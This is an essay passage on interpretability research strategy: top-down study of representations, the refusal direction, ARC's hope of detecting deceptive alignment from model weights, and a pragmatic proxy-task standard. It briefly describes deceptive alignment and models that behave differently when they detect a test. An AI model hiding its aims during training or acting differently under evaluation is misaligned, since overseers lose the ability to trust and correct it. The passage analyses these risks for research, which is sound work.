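Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into finding mechanisms. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against trying to explain networks through their smallest parts. They see networks as complex systems and think researchers should study them from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns in a network's representations. The refusal direction fits this approach fairly well, because researchers found it and used it to control behaviour without first tracing the circuit behind it.

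ARC accepts part of this criticism. It expects the structure of most networks to be far too complex for people to understand fully, so it wants an algorithm rather than a person to use its explanations. This complexity is therefore a weaker objection to ARC's approach than to the search for human-readable circuits. But ARC's approach depends entirely on that algorithm, which does not yet exist for trained language models.

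ARC defends the search mainly by pointing to failures that tests cannot reveal. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training, possibly on every input, but has aims that would lead it to behave badly later. ARC thinks it should be able to detect this during training if it could estimate behaviour directly from a large model's weights. This is a good reason to want such a method, but it is not evidence that one is feasible.

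In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, proposed a more pragmatic standard. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by how they affect behaviour on those tasks. Improving internal measures, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations or how readable its features seem, would no longer count as progress in itself. This is a sensible change, because autoencoders can score well for readability even on networks with random weights.

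Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if the task rules out explanations that would fail at the real goal. The direction that represents bluntness, for instance, would do well on any proxy task in which all the harmful requests were blunt. A pragmatist can answer that this calls for a better proxy task, one that includes polite harmful requests, and that writing one doesn't require a theory of causation.

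That answer works for any condition a developer can reproduce before release, but not for failures too rare to find or for a model that behaves differently whenever it detects a test. Joshi and colleagues' own approach is also weakest in these cases, because it needs data in which the relevant properties vary separately, and developers can't collect such data for conditions they can't reproduce.
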